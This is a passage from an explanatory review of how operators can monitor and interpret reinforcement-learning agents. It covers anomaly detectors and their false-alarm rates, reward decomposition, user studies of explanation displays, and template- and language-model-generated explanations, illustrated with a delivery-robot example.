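| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 | 146 (0.470) |

The four easy anomalies are all corrupted observations. Mittag and colleagues added them to recordings of finished runs, so the agent never acted on the bad readings, whereas it would in a real failure. Late readings are also corrupted observations, but a reading from a few steps ago looks normal by itself, and even the best detector struggled to detect them.

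PEDM had the best AUROC on the last four rows and on average (0.874), but its average delay was 272 steps, the longest of the eight detectors. The delay was long because PEDM's threshold was the highest score on the normal runs held back for calibration. An anomalous step often scored higher than a normal step at the same point in a run but stayed below that threshold until late in the run. On the last row, PEDM never raised an alarm. The fastest detector on that row did, but its AUROC was below 0.5, so its scores didn't indicate whether anything was wrong.

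The size of the change also affects how well PEDM detects it. Its AUROC was only 0.61 when every movement was 15% too large, but 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

The detector that ranked the stuck-engine fault best measures how rarely normal runs visited the current state. It could detect this fault because the spacecraft soon ended up in unusual positions, but Mittag and colleagues caution that this does not amount to identifying an actuator fault. The score alone therefore does not justify showing operators an "engine fault" message.

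### A test of irreversibility

A large prediction error is ambiguous in another way, because some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity with an idea from physics. One model predicts the next state from the current one, and another infers the earlier state from the later one and the action. If a transition is simply hard to predict, both models should do badly, and the difference between their scores should stay normal. The detector, ACTI, raises an alarm when the difference is unusual for that moment of the run.

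The paper compares 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten independently trained agents in each. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. But a control version of ACTI that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and smoothing, did just as well. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, which is not a statistically significant difference, and its alarms came about two steps sooner. The paper recommends this simpler version because the backward model added no measurable benefit.

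The gains came from more ordinary changes. Averaging the score over 20 steps, rather than using a single step's score, raised AUROC by 0.040. Comparing each score with what is normal at that point in a run added 0.009 and made the alarm sound 16 steps earlier. Including the agent's action added 0.010. Nothing in the experiment supports reading the alarm as a warning that the robot is about to do something it can't undo. Without the control, the result could easily have been credited to irreversibility, and an operator might then have read an "irreversibility alarm" that way.

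In this test PEDM took only 12.5 steps on average to raise an alarm. Much of the improvement probably comes from the threshold, which now let through 95% of normal scores instead of all of them. As a result, PEDM raised alarms on about 5% of normal steps, as did nearly every other detector. The anomalies were also easier on the whole, because the main ranking included only the four that the researchers could control properly in all six environments: noise, dropped readings, sudden shifts and stuck actuators. It excluded late readings, one of the hardest anomalies in the earlier benchmark.

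The researchers also tested the detectors on completely normal runs. They labelled the last two-thirds of each run "anomalous", and 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect the change. Scores often drift upwards during a normal run, so comparing late steps with early ones can make a detector look accurate when its score only tracks elapsed time. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by comparing each step with the same step of a matching run without the fault. In the earlier benchmark, that correction cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. For an operator using a fixed threshold, the same drift would cause false alarms that cluster towards the end of each run.

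### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 run in 200 is anomalous, that the detector catches 95% of these, and that 2% of normal runs raise an alarm. Out of 20,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 398 | 19,502 | 19,900 |
| All runs | 493 | 19,507 | 20,000 |

Only 95 of the 493 alarms are right, or about 19%. The detector makes few mistakes on any one normal run, but there are 199 times as many normal runs as anomalous ones. In general, if p is the share of runs that are anomalous, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate:

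share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Catching every anomaly would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 19% to 20%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 49%. When anomalies are rare, the false-alarm rate usually determines how far people can trust an alarm.

The alarm is still informative. It raises the probability of an anomaly from 0.5% to 19%, which may well justify a look at the robot. Silence is informative too, since only about 1 silent run in 3,900 is anomalous. (Both figures assume anomalies of a kind that the detector can catch.)

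An operator can't take p from laboratory results, because benchmarks often use equal numbers of normal and anomalous steps. With that mix, the same detector would be right in 98% of its alarms. The operator has to estimate p from experience, ideally from a log that records past alarms, what people found when they checked, and faults discovered without an alarm. The value of p can also change quickly, for example when builders are at work. If 1 run in 10 is anomalous during that time, 84% of alarms are right.

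Some current detectors also have false-alarm rates above 2%. When Mittag and colleagues lowered ACTI's threshold until it caught 95% of anomalous steps, an average of 12.8% of normal steps exceeded it. At those rates, if 1 step in 200 were anomalous, fewer than 4% of alarms would be right. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts.

Many alarms can still be false even when a detector comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates decisions on held-back data. In its standard form, this method limits the share of normal cases that raise an alarm, but not the share of alarms that are false, because that also depends on p.

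### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a correct alarm may be about something harmless. Suppose painters paint the white corridor green. Every camera image is now unlike anything in training, so the detector raises one alarm after another. But the robot navigates by the edges of the walls, so it still delivers its parcels as usual.

Now suppose there is a blind corner by the kitchen, where people step out carrying hot drinks. The robot bumped into someone there about once a week throughout training. The recorded runs include these collisions, so the detector's score stays low even when the robot is about to hit someone.

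Haider and colleagues (2024) point out that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and their experiments show how hard it is to tell harmless novelty from unsafe novelty. One reason is that none of the 15 detectors in the irreversibility test used the reward, so their scores contained no information about whether an outcome was good or bad. The delivery robot's learned value does contain some of this information, because the robot loses 5 points for every collision.

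Researchers disagree about whether a harmless change should raise an alarm. Haider and colleagues argued in 2023 that it should not if the agent performs as well as before. Their "minor" changes lowered the agent's reward by at most 1% on average. Nasvytis and colleagues later used the same kinds of change to test detection. On the cart-and-pole task, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76 for minor changes but only between 0.55 and 0.71 for severe ones. PEDM scored 0.90 or more on the severe changes.

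DEXTER's alarms on minor changes are useful if the aim is to notice any change, as it might be for a maintenance engineer looking for early wear, but they are a nuisance to someone who wants alarms only for problems. The people who deploy a detector have to decide which kinds of change should raise an alarm before they choose a threshold.

They also have to decide what happens after an alarm. Haider and colleagues (2024) recommend choosing a fallback policy that takes control when the detector raises an alarm, and note that doing nothing is enough in some applications. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but a spacecraft that switches off its engines during a landing will crash. In that case, a false alarm could do more damage than the novelty the detector was meant to catch.

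For the detector with the 2% false-alarm rate, an operator's screen could fairly show this sentence:

"This run differs from the training runs more than 98% of normal runs do."

If the log of past alarms supports it, the screen could add that about one alarm in five has turned out to be a real change. This sentence would go too far:

"There is a 98% chance that the robot is in danger."

The 98% is the share of normal runs that raise no alarm. The probability that this run is anomalous is about 19%, and the detector did not estimate the probability that it is dangerous.

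## How can a prediction be split into parts that a person can name?

The delivery robot's value combines all its predicted rewards and penalties into one number. When that number falls from 10 to 5 in front of the crates, the operator can't tell whether the robot now predicts a late parcel or a crash.

*Reward decomposition* keeps the ingredients apart. The designers sort the rewards into named kinds, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each kind. (Each of these is a general value function whose signal is that kind of reward.) For the delivery robot, the kinds could be "delivery", worth 20 points, and "collisions", worth −5 each. The robot adds the two Q-values and takes the action with the highest total, so it still chooses by a single number. At the junction, the parts might look like this:

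| | Delivery | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10.4 | −0.4 | 10 |
| Turn right | 7.2 | −0.2 | 7 |
| Left minus right | +3.2 | −0.2 | +3 |

Turning left has the higher total because its predicted delivery reward is 3.2 points higher, while its predicted collision penalty is only 0.2 points larger. Saulières calls a comparison like the last row a reward difference explanation. With a dozen kinds of reward, the row gets long. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which in this example is delivery alone.

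Researchers usually draw the parts as bars. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) also describes drawing each part's Q-values as a heatmap over the agent's surroundings. On a floor plan, this could show an operator where the robot predicts collisions.

Splitting the reward doesn't necessarily make the agent perform worse. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports similar average rewards for a simulated driving agent trained with and without the split. But the task has to supply each kind of reward separately, and *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) points out that most environments don't.

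### Splitting the prediction error

The value-prediction error splits in the same way. For each kind of reward c:

δ_c = r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the robot takes next. Suppose that when the crates come into view, the delivery part is 11 and the collision part is −6, which together make the 5. (At 5 points each, −6 is more than one collision, as if the robot were going to bump into the crates repeatedly.)

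| Part | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 + 0.9 × 11 − 10.4 | −0.5 |
| Collisions | 0 + 0.9 × (−6) − (−0.4) | −5.0 |
| Total | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 | −5.5 |

Collision risk accounts for −5.0 of the error, while an apparent delay accounts for only −0.5. An operator who saw only the total might have warned the recipient that the parcel would be late. Seeing the parts makes stopping the robot the more obvious response.

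The parts can also show errors that cancel in the total. If the delivery error were +4 and the collision error −4, δ would be zero, and an operator who saw only δ would not know that the robot's prospects had changed.

The parts add up to δ only if they all use the same next action. Suppose going ahead is worth 11 for delivery and −6 for collisions, a total of 5, while turning away is worth 5 and −1, a total of 4, so the robot goes ahead. If each part used its own best action instead, the delivery part would still be based on going ahead, worth 11, but the collision part would be based on turning away, worth −1. The collision error would then be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.4 = −0.5, and the two errors would add up to −1.0 instead of −5.5. The display would leave out most of the collision risk.

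### When the reward is due

Calling the −0.5 a delay is a guess, because the delivery part also falls if the parcel has become less likely to arrive at all.

*Temporal reward decomposition*, which Towers developed, can separate these cases. Instead of one Q-value, the agent outputs a list with the discounted reward it predicts for each of the next N steps and a final entry for everything after that. The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value. In Towers's example, a drone with a discount of 0.95 can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each or up to a chest worth 4. The Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which are hard to tell apart. The lists are easy to tell apart:

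- down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]
- up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]

Towers trains the agent using the fact that a reward three steps away should be two steps away after the next move. The learning rule therefore compares each entry with the discounted value of the entry one place earlier in the next list. The first entry is compared with the reward that actually arrives, and the last one covers whatever reward remains. Each entry therefore has its own error, and these errors also add up to δ.

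Suppose the delivery robot looks two steps ahead and predicts a certain delivery on the second step. With its usual discount of 0.9, its list is [0, 18, 0]. One move later the list should be [20, 0, 0]. Two different kinds of bad news would produce the same δ:

| What has changed | New list | Error of each entry | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery will take one step longer | [0, 18, 0] | 0, −18, +16.2 | −1.8 |
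| Delivery now has a 10% chance of failing | [18, 0, 0] | 0, −1.8, 0 | −1.8 |

A delay moves the reward to a later entry, while doubt shrinks it where it stands.

Towers retrained existing agents for Atari video games to produce such lists. The lists in the main examples were 40 steps long, and in tests with shorter lists the retrained agents scored close to the originals. Where a game's rewards are either 0 or 1, each entry, after removing the discount, is the probability of a reward at that step. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The nearest rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while the distant ones spread over several steps because their timing was less certain.

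Comparing the lists for two actions can show how much a choice matters. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing immediately brought a reward slightly sooner than doing nothing, and after that the two lists converged. An operator could see from this that waiting would only delay the reward slightly.

The method is less useful when rewards are rare. If the robot needs 200 steps to deliver a parcel, a 40-step list is mostly zeros followed by one large final entry. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), which presents the same method, groups several steps into each entry so that the list covers more steps, but the timing is less exact. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value both by name and by step, so a display could show a predicted collision three steps ahead.

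### Two surveys, one of them about forecasts

In the first of Towers's two user surveys, 26 students compared videos of an agent's past behaviour with *saliency maps*, images that highlight the parts of the input that most influence the agent's output. On average, they preferred the videos in 83% of direct comparisons. The students gave only opinions, so the survey could not establish whether the videos helped anyone understand the agent. It also did not test temporal reward decomposition.

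In the second survey, 100 participants answered questions that had right answers. Towers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and had to pick the agent's goal. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

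| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of similar past situations | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the coming rewards | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The forecast consisted of a bar chart from temporal reward decomposition and a summary written by a language model. About half the time, participants correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, but they were right only about 30% of the time for the other three agents. The life-losing agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants probably noticed the minus signs and made little use of the timing. They also rated the forecast the hardest explanation to use, and several said they couldn't interpret the graph.

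This is a poor result for non-experts, but the task was unlike most operators' work. A person supervising a delivery robot already knows its goal and wants to find out whether the parcel is on schedule. Neither survey tested whether a list of future rewards helps people judge that.

### Do people understand reward bars?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of named parts in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The 124 participants, who had never taken an AI course, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. The agent learned six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a friendly one.

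One group saw only the game. Another also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted the agent's attack before they saw its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, meaning their beliefs about how the agent works.

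Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw only the game. The bars may still be useful by themselves, since Anderson and colleagues found a significant difference when they compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who hadn't. The same comparison for saliency maps fell just short of significance.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three decision points, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. The combination also took longer to study, and its group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

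Later studies found clearer benefits, but with an easier question. Septon and colleagues asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or changing lanes. They tested 127 people with simulated driving and 159 with Pac-Man, and reward bars improved the answers in both. Showing especially important moments instead of typical ones brought no further improvement overall, though it may have helped in close cases. In one such case, a driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars were right 55% of the time when they saw important moments and 44% when they saw typical ones. Without bars, the figures were 26% and 18%.

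Bars suit a question about priorities because they almost show the answer. Septon and colleagues suggest that the method may have suited their task too well. Their results are good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that the bars help people predict what an agent will do or decide when to overrule it.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combined the bars with videos of what would have happened if the driving agent had taken its second-best action. In a study with 115 people, participants answered an average of 45% of questions correctly with bars, 42% with videos and 64% with both. In a second study, 49 people each tried all three, and the averages were 48% with bars, 40% with videos and 63% with both. However, 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and one participant called it too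 confusing.

Besides adding videos, the combined display showed bars for both the chosen action and the rejected one, while people who saw only bars saw them just for the chosen action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from being able to compare two actions part by part, which was the purpose of reward decomposition.

### Models that learn the influence of each reward

Reward decomposition changes what the agent itself learns. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent alone and train extra models beside it, called *influence predictors*. Each one watches the agent's experience during training and learns about a single source of reward:

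U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × the highest U_c(s′, a′)

The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so a penalty counts as a strong influence. Each predictor's total is also calculated as if the agent's next action will be the one that makes that total largest. For a source of danger, that is the action leading most directly into it. In the paper's grid world, hitting a dangerous object loses the agent 1 point. The predictors' discount is 0.5, so the influence is 1 for an action that runs into the object, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 two steps earlier.

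An influence value measures how close a danger is, not how likely the agent is to meet it. A robot that always passes a stairwell safely would still have a high "stairs" influence there. Because the predictors assume different next actions, their values may not add up to the agent's own value, even with the signs restored.

To explain why the agent went up and not down, the program simulates both routes and averages each influence along each one. It then produces a sentence, for example a warning that the lower route passes near dangerous blue obstacles. The method requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment, which not every real robot has.

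Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the sentences with 81 people, who had to predict whether an agent would go up or down around a wall. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants weren't told which. The researchers rigged the first round so that everybody guessed wrong, then gave an explanation from which participants could learn the rule for the next two rounds.

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
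|---|---|
| Sentence from the influence predictors | 85.7% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 66.7% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. Each group had about 20 people, so the lead over Q-values amounts to four people. The sentences also named the dangerous objects, which was the information participants lacked. A fixed label such as "blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test one. The study is therefore stronger evidence for naming the cause of a penalty than for this way of calculating influence.

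Since the predictors are separate from the agent, their predictions may not match its choices. Alabdulkarim and colleagues scored each action by subtracting its negative influence from its positive influence. The agent took the highest-scoring action in 72% of cases, and a classifier trained on the same influences matched the agent's action in 76%. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, and above 90% at higher thresholds. An operator could reasonably give more weight to these explanations near a goal or a danger than in the empty middle of the map.

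In a more complex game with 15 influence predictors, the predictors' combined value differed from the agent's own value by only about 3% on average over nine runs. That test had no human participants, so it did not show whether people could follow explanations with so many parts.

### What a name leaves out

The designers choose the names, and the agent's behaviour doesn't determine them. The delivery robot's designers could record its 20 points as 15 for "delivery" and 5 for "undamaged parcel". If the robot always earned the two together, it would act as before, but the operator would see different bars. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives this job to a language model, which takes the reward function's code and returns a set of parts with short names. That saves the designers work, but someone still has to check that the parts match the distinctions an operator cares about. For example, a single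 bar for "collisions" wouldn't distinguish hitting a crate from hitting a person.

Sometimes the display has no bar for the most important part of a prediction. In the driving studies by Septon and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues, the agent lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars covered only the three positive rewards, such as the one for driving in the right-hand lane. An impending crash could have shortened those bars, because it would end the drive, but the display would not have shown that a crash was the reason. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users, before splitting the reward, which parts they would find meaningful.

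The length of a bar can mislead even when the bar is well chosen. A long bar may reflect many small rewards. In Pac-Man, an ordinary pill earned less than anything else, yet an agent with no special weighting concentrated on pills because the maze was full of them. A long bar may also have no bearing on the decision. If two routes are both worth 10 for delivery, but one is worth −1 for collisions and the other −3, the agent chooses the first because of the difference between the short collision bars. A person who sees only the chosen route's bars can't tell this.

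Part of a prediction can also be wrong. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' study predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even for many actions that attacked an enemy. It had learned these values during training, when it sometimes attacked friendly units at random as it explored. It kept predicting the penalties after the random attacks stopped. Because the agent played well, its actions gave little sign of the fault. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed it, and all 8 had seen the reward bars. The bars showed the mistake, but most people who looked at them took the mistaken parts at face value or missed the problem.

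Finally, knowing which part of a prediction changed doesn't explain why it changed. The robot's collision error of −5.0 has as many possible causes as the total error did. Anderson and colleagues drew a separate saliency map for each reward bar, which can narrow the search by showing what the collision prediction depends on. But the map may highlight the same patch of the image whether the cause is real crates or a smear on the lens.

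## How is a number turned into a sentence, and what is lost on the way?

An operator who knows which part of a prediction has changed still has to decide what to do about a number such as −5.5, and a sentence could make that easier. To write that sentence, a programmer or a language model has to choose a signal, compare it with its normal range, infer a cause, choose words and suggest an action. Each step loses information, and inferring a cause can also add claims that the signal doesn't support.

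### From −5.5 to advice

Choosing the signal already leaves a lot out. The prediction behind the robot's δ mostly concerns the next ten steps, or about half a minute if the robot acts every three seconds, and it assumes that the robot keeps following its current policy. An operator who reads only that "the outlook has got worse" can't tell whether this refers to the next half-minute or the whole afternoon, or whether sending the robot another way would help.

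Comparing an error with a normal range replaces an amount with a judgement. If 95% of the robot's errors lie between −2 and +2, an error of −5.5 is unusual. But if people often meet the robot at this junction and take the parcel, errors of −5.5 and +5.5 may be routine here, though unusual everywhere else. A reader who sees only the word "unusual" can't tell which comparison the program made. If the program uses a score that ignores the sign, such as unexpected demon error, the reader also can't tell whether the surprise was good or bad.

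At least five situations produce the same value, −5.5, so the program has to pick one to infer a cause. The resulting sentence omits the other situations and any doubt about the choice.

The wording removes more of the scale. "A sharp drop" could describe either −5.5 or −9, and "soon" could mean three seconds or thirty.

Advice depends on facts that the agent's internal signals don't contain, such as whether the parcel is urgent and whether anyone is nearby. It is also uncertain whenever the cause is uncertain. If crates are to blame in six cases out of ten, an operator told to "move the crates" will make a wasted trip in the other four.

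### Three sentences about the same error

Here are three ways to tell an operator about the robot's −5.5:

- **Report:** "The forecast that the robot made at the junction now looks 5.5 points too high. A delivery is worth 20."
- **Unsupported cause:** "Crates are blocking the corridor, so the parcel will be late."
- **Check:** "The robot's forecast fell sharply as it entered the left-hand corridor. Please check that the corridor is clear and that the camera lens is clean."

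The sentence keeps the error's sign, size and timing. It also gives the value of a delivery, so the operator has something to compare 5.5 with. But it is little help to an operator who doesn't know what to do about a bad forecast.

The sentence about crates is the easiest to read, but it makes two claims that δ can't support. A smear on the lens would produce the same δ. The sentence also draws attention to the wrong problem, because when the robot's reward was split into named parts, collision risk accounted for most of the error and delay for very little. If there are crates in the corridor, the operator will find them and trust the next such sentence more, even though the program guessed.

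The request for a check doesn't include a cause, but it still depends on knowledge from outside the signal, because someone had to decide that the corridor and the lens were worth checking. If both are fine, the operator can let the robot continue, because the other three causes require either more trips or no action.

### One sentence for five internal states

A vaguer sentence avoids false claims, but mostly by saying little. Consider "The robot is unsure about this corridor." It would be a fair description of any of these states:

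| What is going on inside the robot | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| It has driven here only three times | Let it practise |
| Outcomes here vary a lot, and its average is correct | Nothing |
| Its last ten errors here were all close to −5.5 | Check the corridor and the lens |
| The walls are newly green, so the anomaly score is high | Nothing, if deliveries go on as usual |
| Left and right have almost the same Q-value | Nothing, since either will do |

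An operator can't choose among these responses from the sentence alone. The designers could avoid this by giving each signal its own phrase, such as "has rarely been here" for the visit count and "outcomes vary here" for the variance.

The same ambiguity arises when a program explains an agent from its behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated rescue team, in which an "engineer" clears rubble so that a "medic" can reach victims. When the engineer moves east from a certain room, its policy could be to clear rubble as soon as it finds any or to explore every room before clearing anything. The explanation "The engineer is heading east to help with the rescue" fits both policies, even though they lead to different actions next.

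To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues train a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For one engineer, the questions leading to "go east" are about rubble, and for the other, they are mostly about which rooms are unexplored. A language model then turns the path of questions into a sentence. That sentence describes the tree, so it describes the agent only as well as the tree imitates it.

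### Fixed templates

The simplest way to write the sentence is to fill in the blanks in a template such as "Forecast error at [place]: [δ] points. Normal range here: [low] to [high]." The same numbers always produce the same words, so an engineer can check every possible output before an operator sees any of them.

In 2017, Hayes and Shah built a system that uses templates to answer people's questions about when a robot will take a certain action. The system looks for a logical expression that covers most of the relevant situations and converts it into text (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025, *ASQ-IT*). People can ask only the kinds of question for which the programmers wrote a template.

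*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure how much information is lost when such a template puts numbers into words. The researchers' program labels each of an agent's readings with a word such as "low" or "high" and writes sentences about the conditions under which the agent takes each action. It then converts the sentences back into rules and checks how often the rules choose the same action as the agent. The researchers tested this on three standard simulations and on an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas.

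With two levels, "low" and "high", the rules had an average F1 score of 59.1. (F1 runs from 0 to 100, and missed and mistaken uses of an action both lower it.) With five levels, from "very low" to "very high", the score rose to 75.1, but the explanations also got longer, from an average of about 15 conditions to 20. A sixth level didn't raise the score, and a seventh lowered it slightly. Hayes and Shah's method, which is limited to two levels, produced no explanation in two of the four tasks because "low" and "high" could not separate the situations in which the agent acted differently.

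Terra and colleagues also point out that an expert and a program may set different thresholds for the same word. A radio engineer may call signal quality "high" above 13 decibels, while the agent's decisions separate more cleanly at 10. If the program uses 10, its sentences match the agent's decisions better but mislead the engineer, who still reads "high" as above 13. Printing the threshold beside the word would solve this.

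Templates can also be tailored to different readers. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a training assistant by Elizalde and colleagues that has separate templates for novice, intermediate and advanced operators. When a trainee makes a mistake, the assistant gives the best action, a reason and a diagram that highlights the most relevant variable. Experts have to supply the reasons in advance, so the assistant can't give a reason they didn't think of.

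### Letting the agent's statistics choose the moment

An agent that computes a δ every few seconds produces far more sentences than anyone will read. Sequeira and Gervasio's own method selects a few moments worth showing, using records that a simple agent can easily keep: how often it has visited each situation, which actions it took there, what happened next and what it predicted. The method picks out four kinds of material:

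- situations that are very common or very rare
- situations in which the agent nearly always did the same thing, or did many different things
- peaks and troughs, where the agent's value is at least as high, or at least as low, as in every situation that can follow
- the most likely route from a trough to a peak

To find the "uncertain" situations, the method measures how evenly the agent spread its choices:

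evenness = −(sum of p × ln p) / ln N

Here p is the share of visits on which the agent took a particular action and N is the number of actions. If the delivery robot took each of its four actions on a quarter of its visits, the evenness is 1. If it turned left on 97% of visits and took each of the others on 1%, the evenness is about 0.12. Because the counts in the study included training, high evenness could also mean that the agent once explored a lot there, so "The agent is uncertain here" would be a poor translation.

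Sequeira and Gervasio turned the selected moments into short videos, showed them to 82 people, and analyzed the responses of 77. The videos showed three agents playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river, but the participants thought the players were human. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The third lost 10,000 points whenever it drowned, compared with 200 for the others, and never got across the river.

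There were 11 kinds of video summary, and each participant saw six of them. Most consisted of four clips, each about five seconds long. Participants then rated how capable each player was and how much help it needed. This table gives the mismatch between their relative ratings of the three agents and the agents' relative performance, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different):

| Moments in the video | Mismatch on skill | Mismatch on need for help |
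|---|---|---|
| Peaks only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Troughs only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Common situations only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Peaks and troughs | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One route from trough to peak | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who watched videos of common situations judged the agents' relative skill accurately but were badly wrong about which agent needed help. Videos of rare situations had the opposite effect. Videos that combined opposite extremes worked well for both questions, but videos that combined everything did not, and people felt least confident after watching them. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety confused viewers.

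None of the 11 summaries gave people an accurate idea of how poorly the third agent performed in absolute terms. People thought it needed practice everywhere, although its main problem was not jumping onto the logs. The videos had no captions, so people couldn't tell why the program had picked a clip or how typical it was. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding short descriptions and some overall performance figures. For the delivery robot, a caption could read "One of the 5 worst forecast errors in 2,000 trips", which the clip alone would not show.

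Viewers can also select the clips themselves. In *ASQ-IT*, they use menus to request, for example, clips of a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. Amitai and colleagues found that people with some knowledge of AI were better at spotting an agent's faults with this tool than with a fixed summary. But a viewer who doesn't suspect a problem may never ask for the clip that would reveal it.

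### Language models that call explanation tools

Language models remove the need to phrase a question in a particular way. *TalkToAgent* divides the job among five copies of a language model with different instructions:

- The *coordinator* reads the question and chooses an explanation tool.
- The *explainer* describes the tool's output in words.
- The *coder* writes programs for the tools when necessary, such as an alternative policy that the user wants to compare with the agent's.
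- The *evaluator* checks whether that policy does what the user asked.
- The *debugger* suggests repairs when the code fails.

The test case was a simulated plant with four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltage of two pumps and tries to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects more than one tank, so correcting one level can disturb another. A user can ask which reading most influenced an action and what the agent expects to gain. The user can also ask what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action, acted in a "more conservative" style or followed an entirely different policy.

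On 90 sample questions, the best of four models chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included examples, and 96.6% without them. The smallest model chose correctly 88.7% of the time with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes came from requests that more than one tool could have handled, such as "keep the same action". These figures don't measure whether the system's final sentence was true.

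Writing new policies was harder. The researchers repeated ten such requests seven times and allowed up to ten attempts at each. Some programs crashed, and others ran but did not do what was requested, for example by failing to set a pump to its maximum when a tank was low. The debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same kind of error.

The sample answers are clear and mostly cautious, but it's hard to tell which parts come from a measurement. One user asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds. The tool simulates this and finds that the water levels stray much further from their targets. The answer reports this result and attributes it to "strong hydraulic coupling" between the tanks. That cause is probably right, given how the plant works, but the tool computed only levels and rewards. The explainer is instructed to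 relate the results to a written description of the plant, and its answer doesn't separate the simulated result from the explanation added to it.

Another user asks what the agent is trying to achieve "in the long run". The agent's discount factor is 0.9 and each step takes 20 seconds, so its predictions mostly cover the next 200 seconds of an 8,000-second simulation. The answer describes priorities "in the immediate future" and afterwards, but doesn't mention this 200-second horizon. An operator could easily mistake the answer for a plan for the whole shift.

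*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) presents a similar system with a more visible intermediate stage. The system approximates the controller with a handful of if-then rules, and a language model summarizes them in a paragraph. For a cart balancing a pole, one rule sets the force at about −21,300 when the pole leans to the negative side and is rotating further that way. In the paragraph, both this force and another rule's force of about −16,000 become "a strong negative force".

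A reader with both the rules and the paragraph can also see what the language model added. The paragraph describes the controller as pushing against the pole's motion, but the rules specify only that the force usually has the same sign as the speed of rotation. Whether such a push opposes the motion depends on the cart's mechanics, which the rules leave out.

The system has an optional "counselor" that answers follow-up questions using only the finished report. Yin and colleagues restrict it this way to stop it from inventing things, but the counselor therefore can't restore any number the report left out. Another optional part, the "monitor", reads the log and warns the user if the rules imitate the controller badly. Without that warning, the user could read a clear description of rules that the controller doesn't follow.

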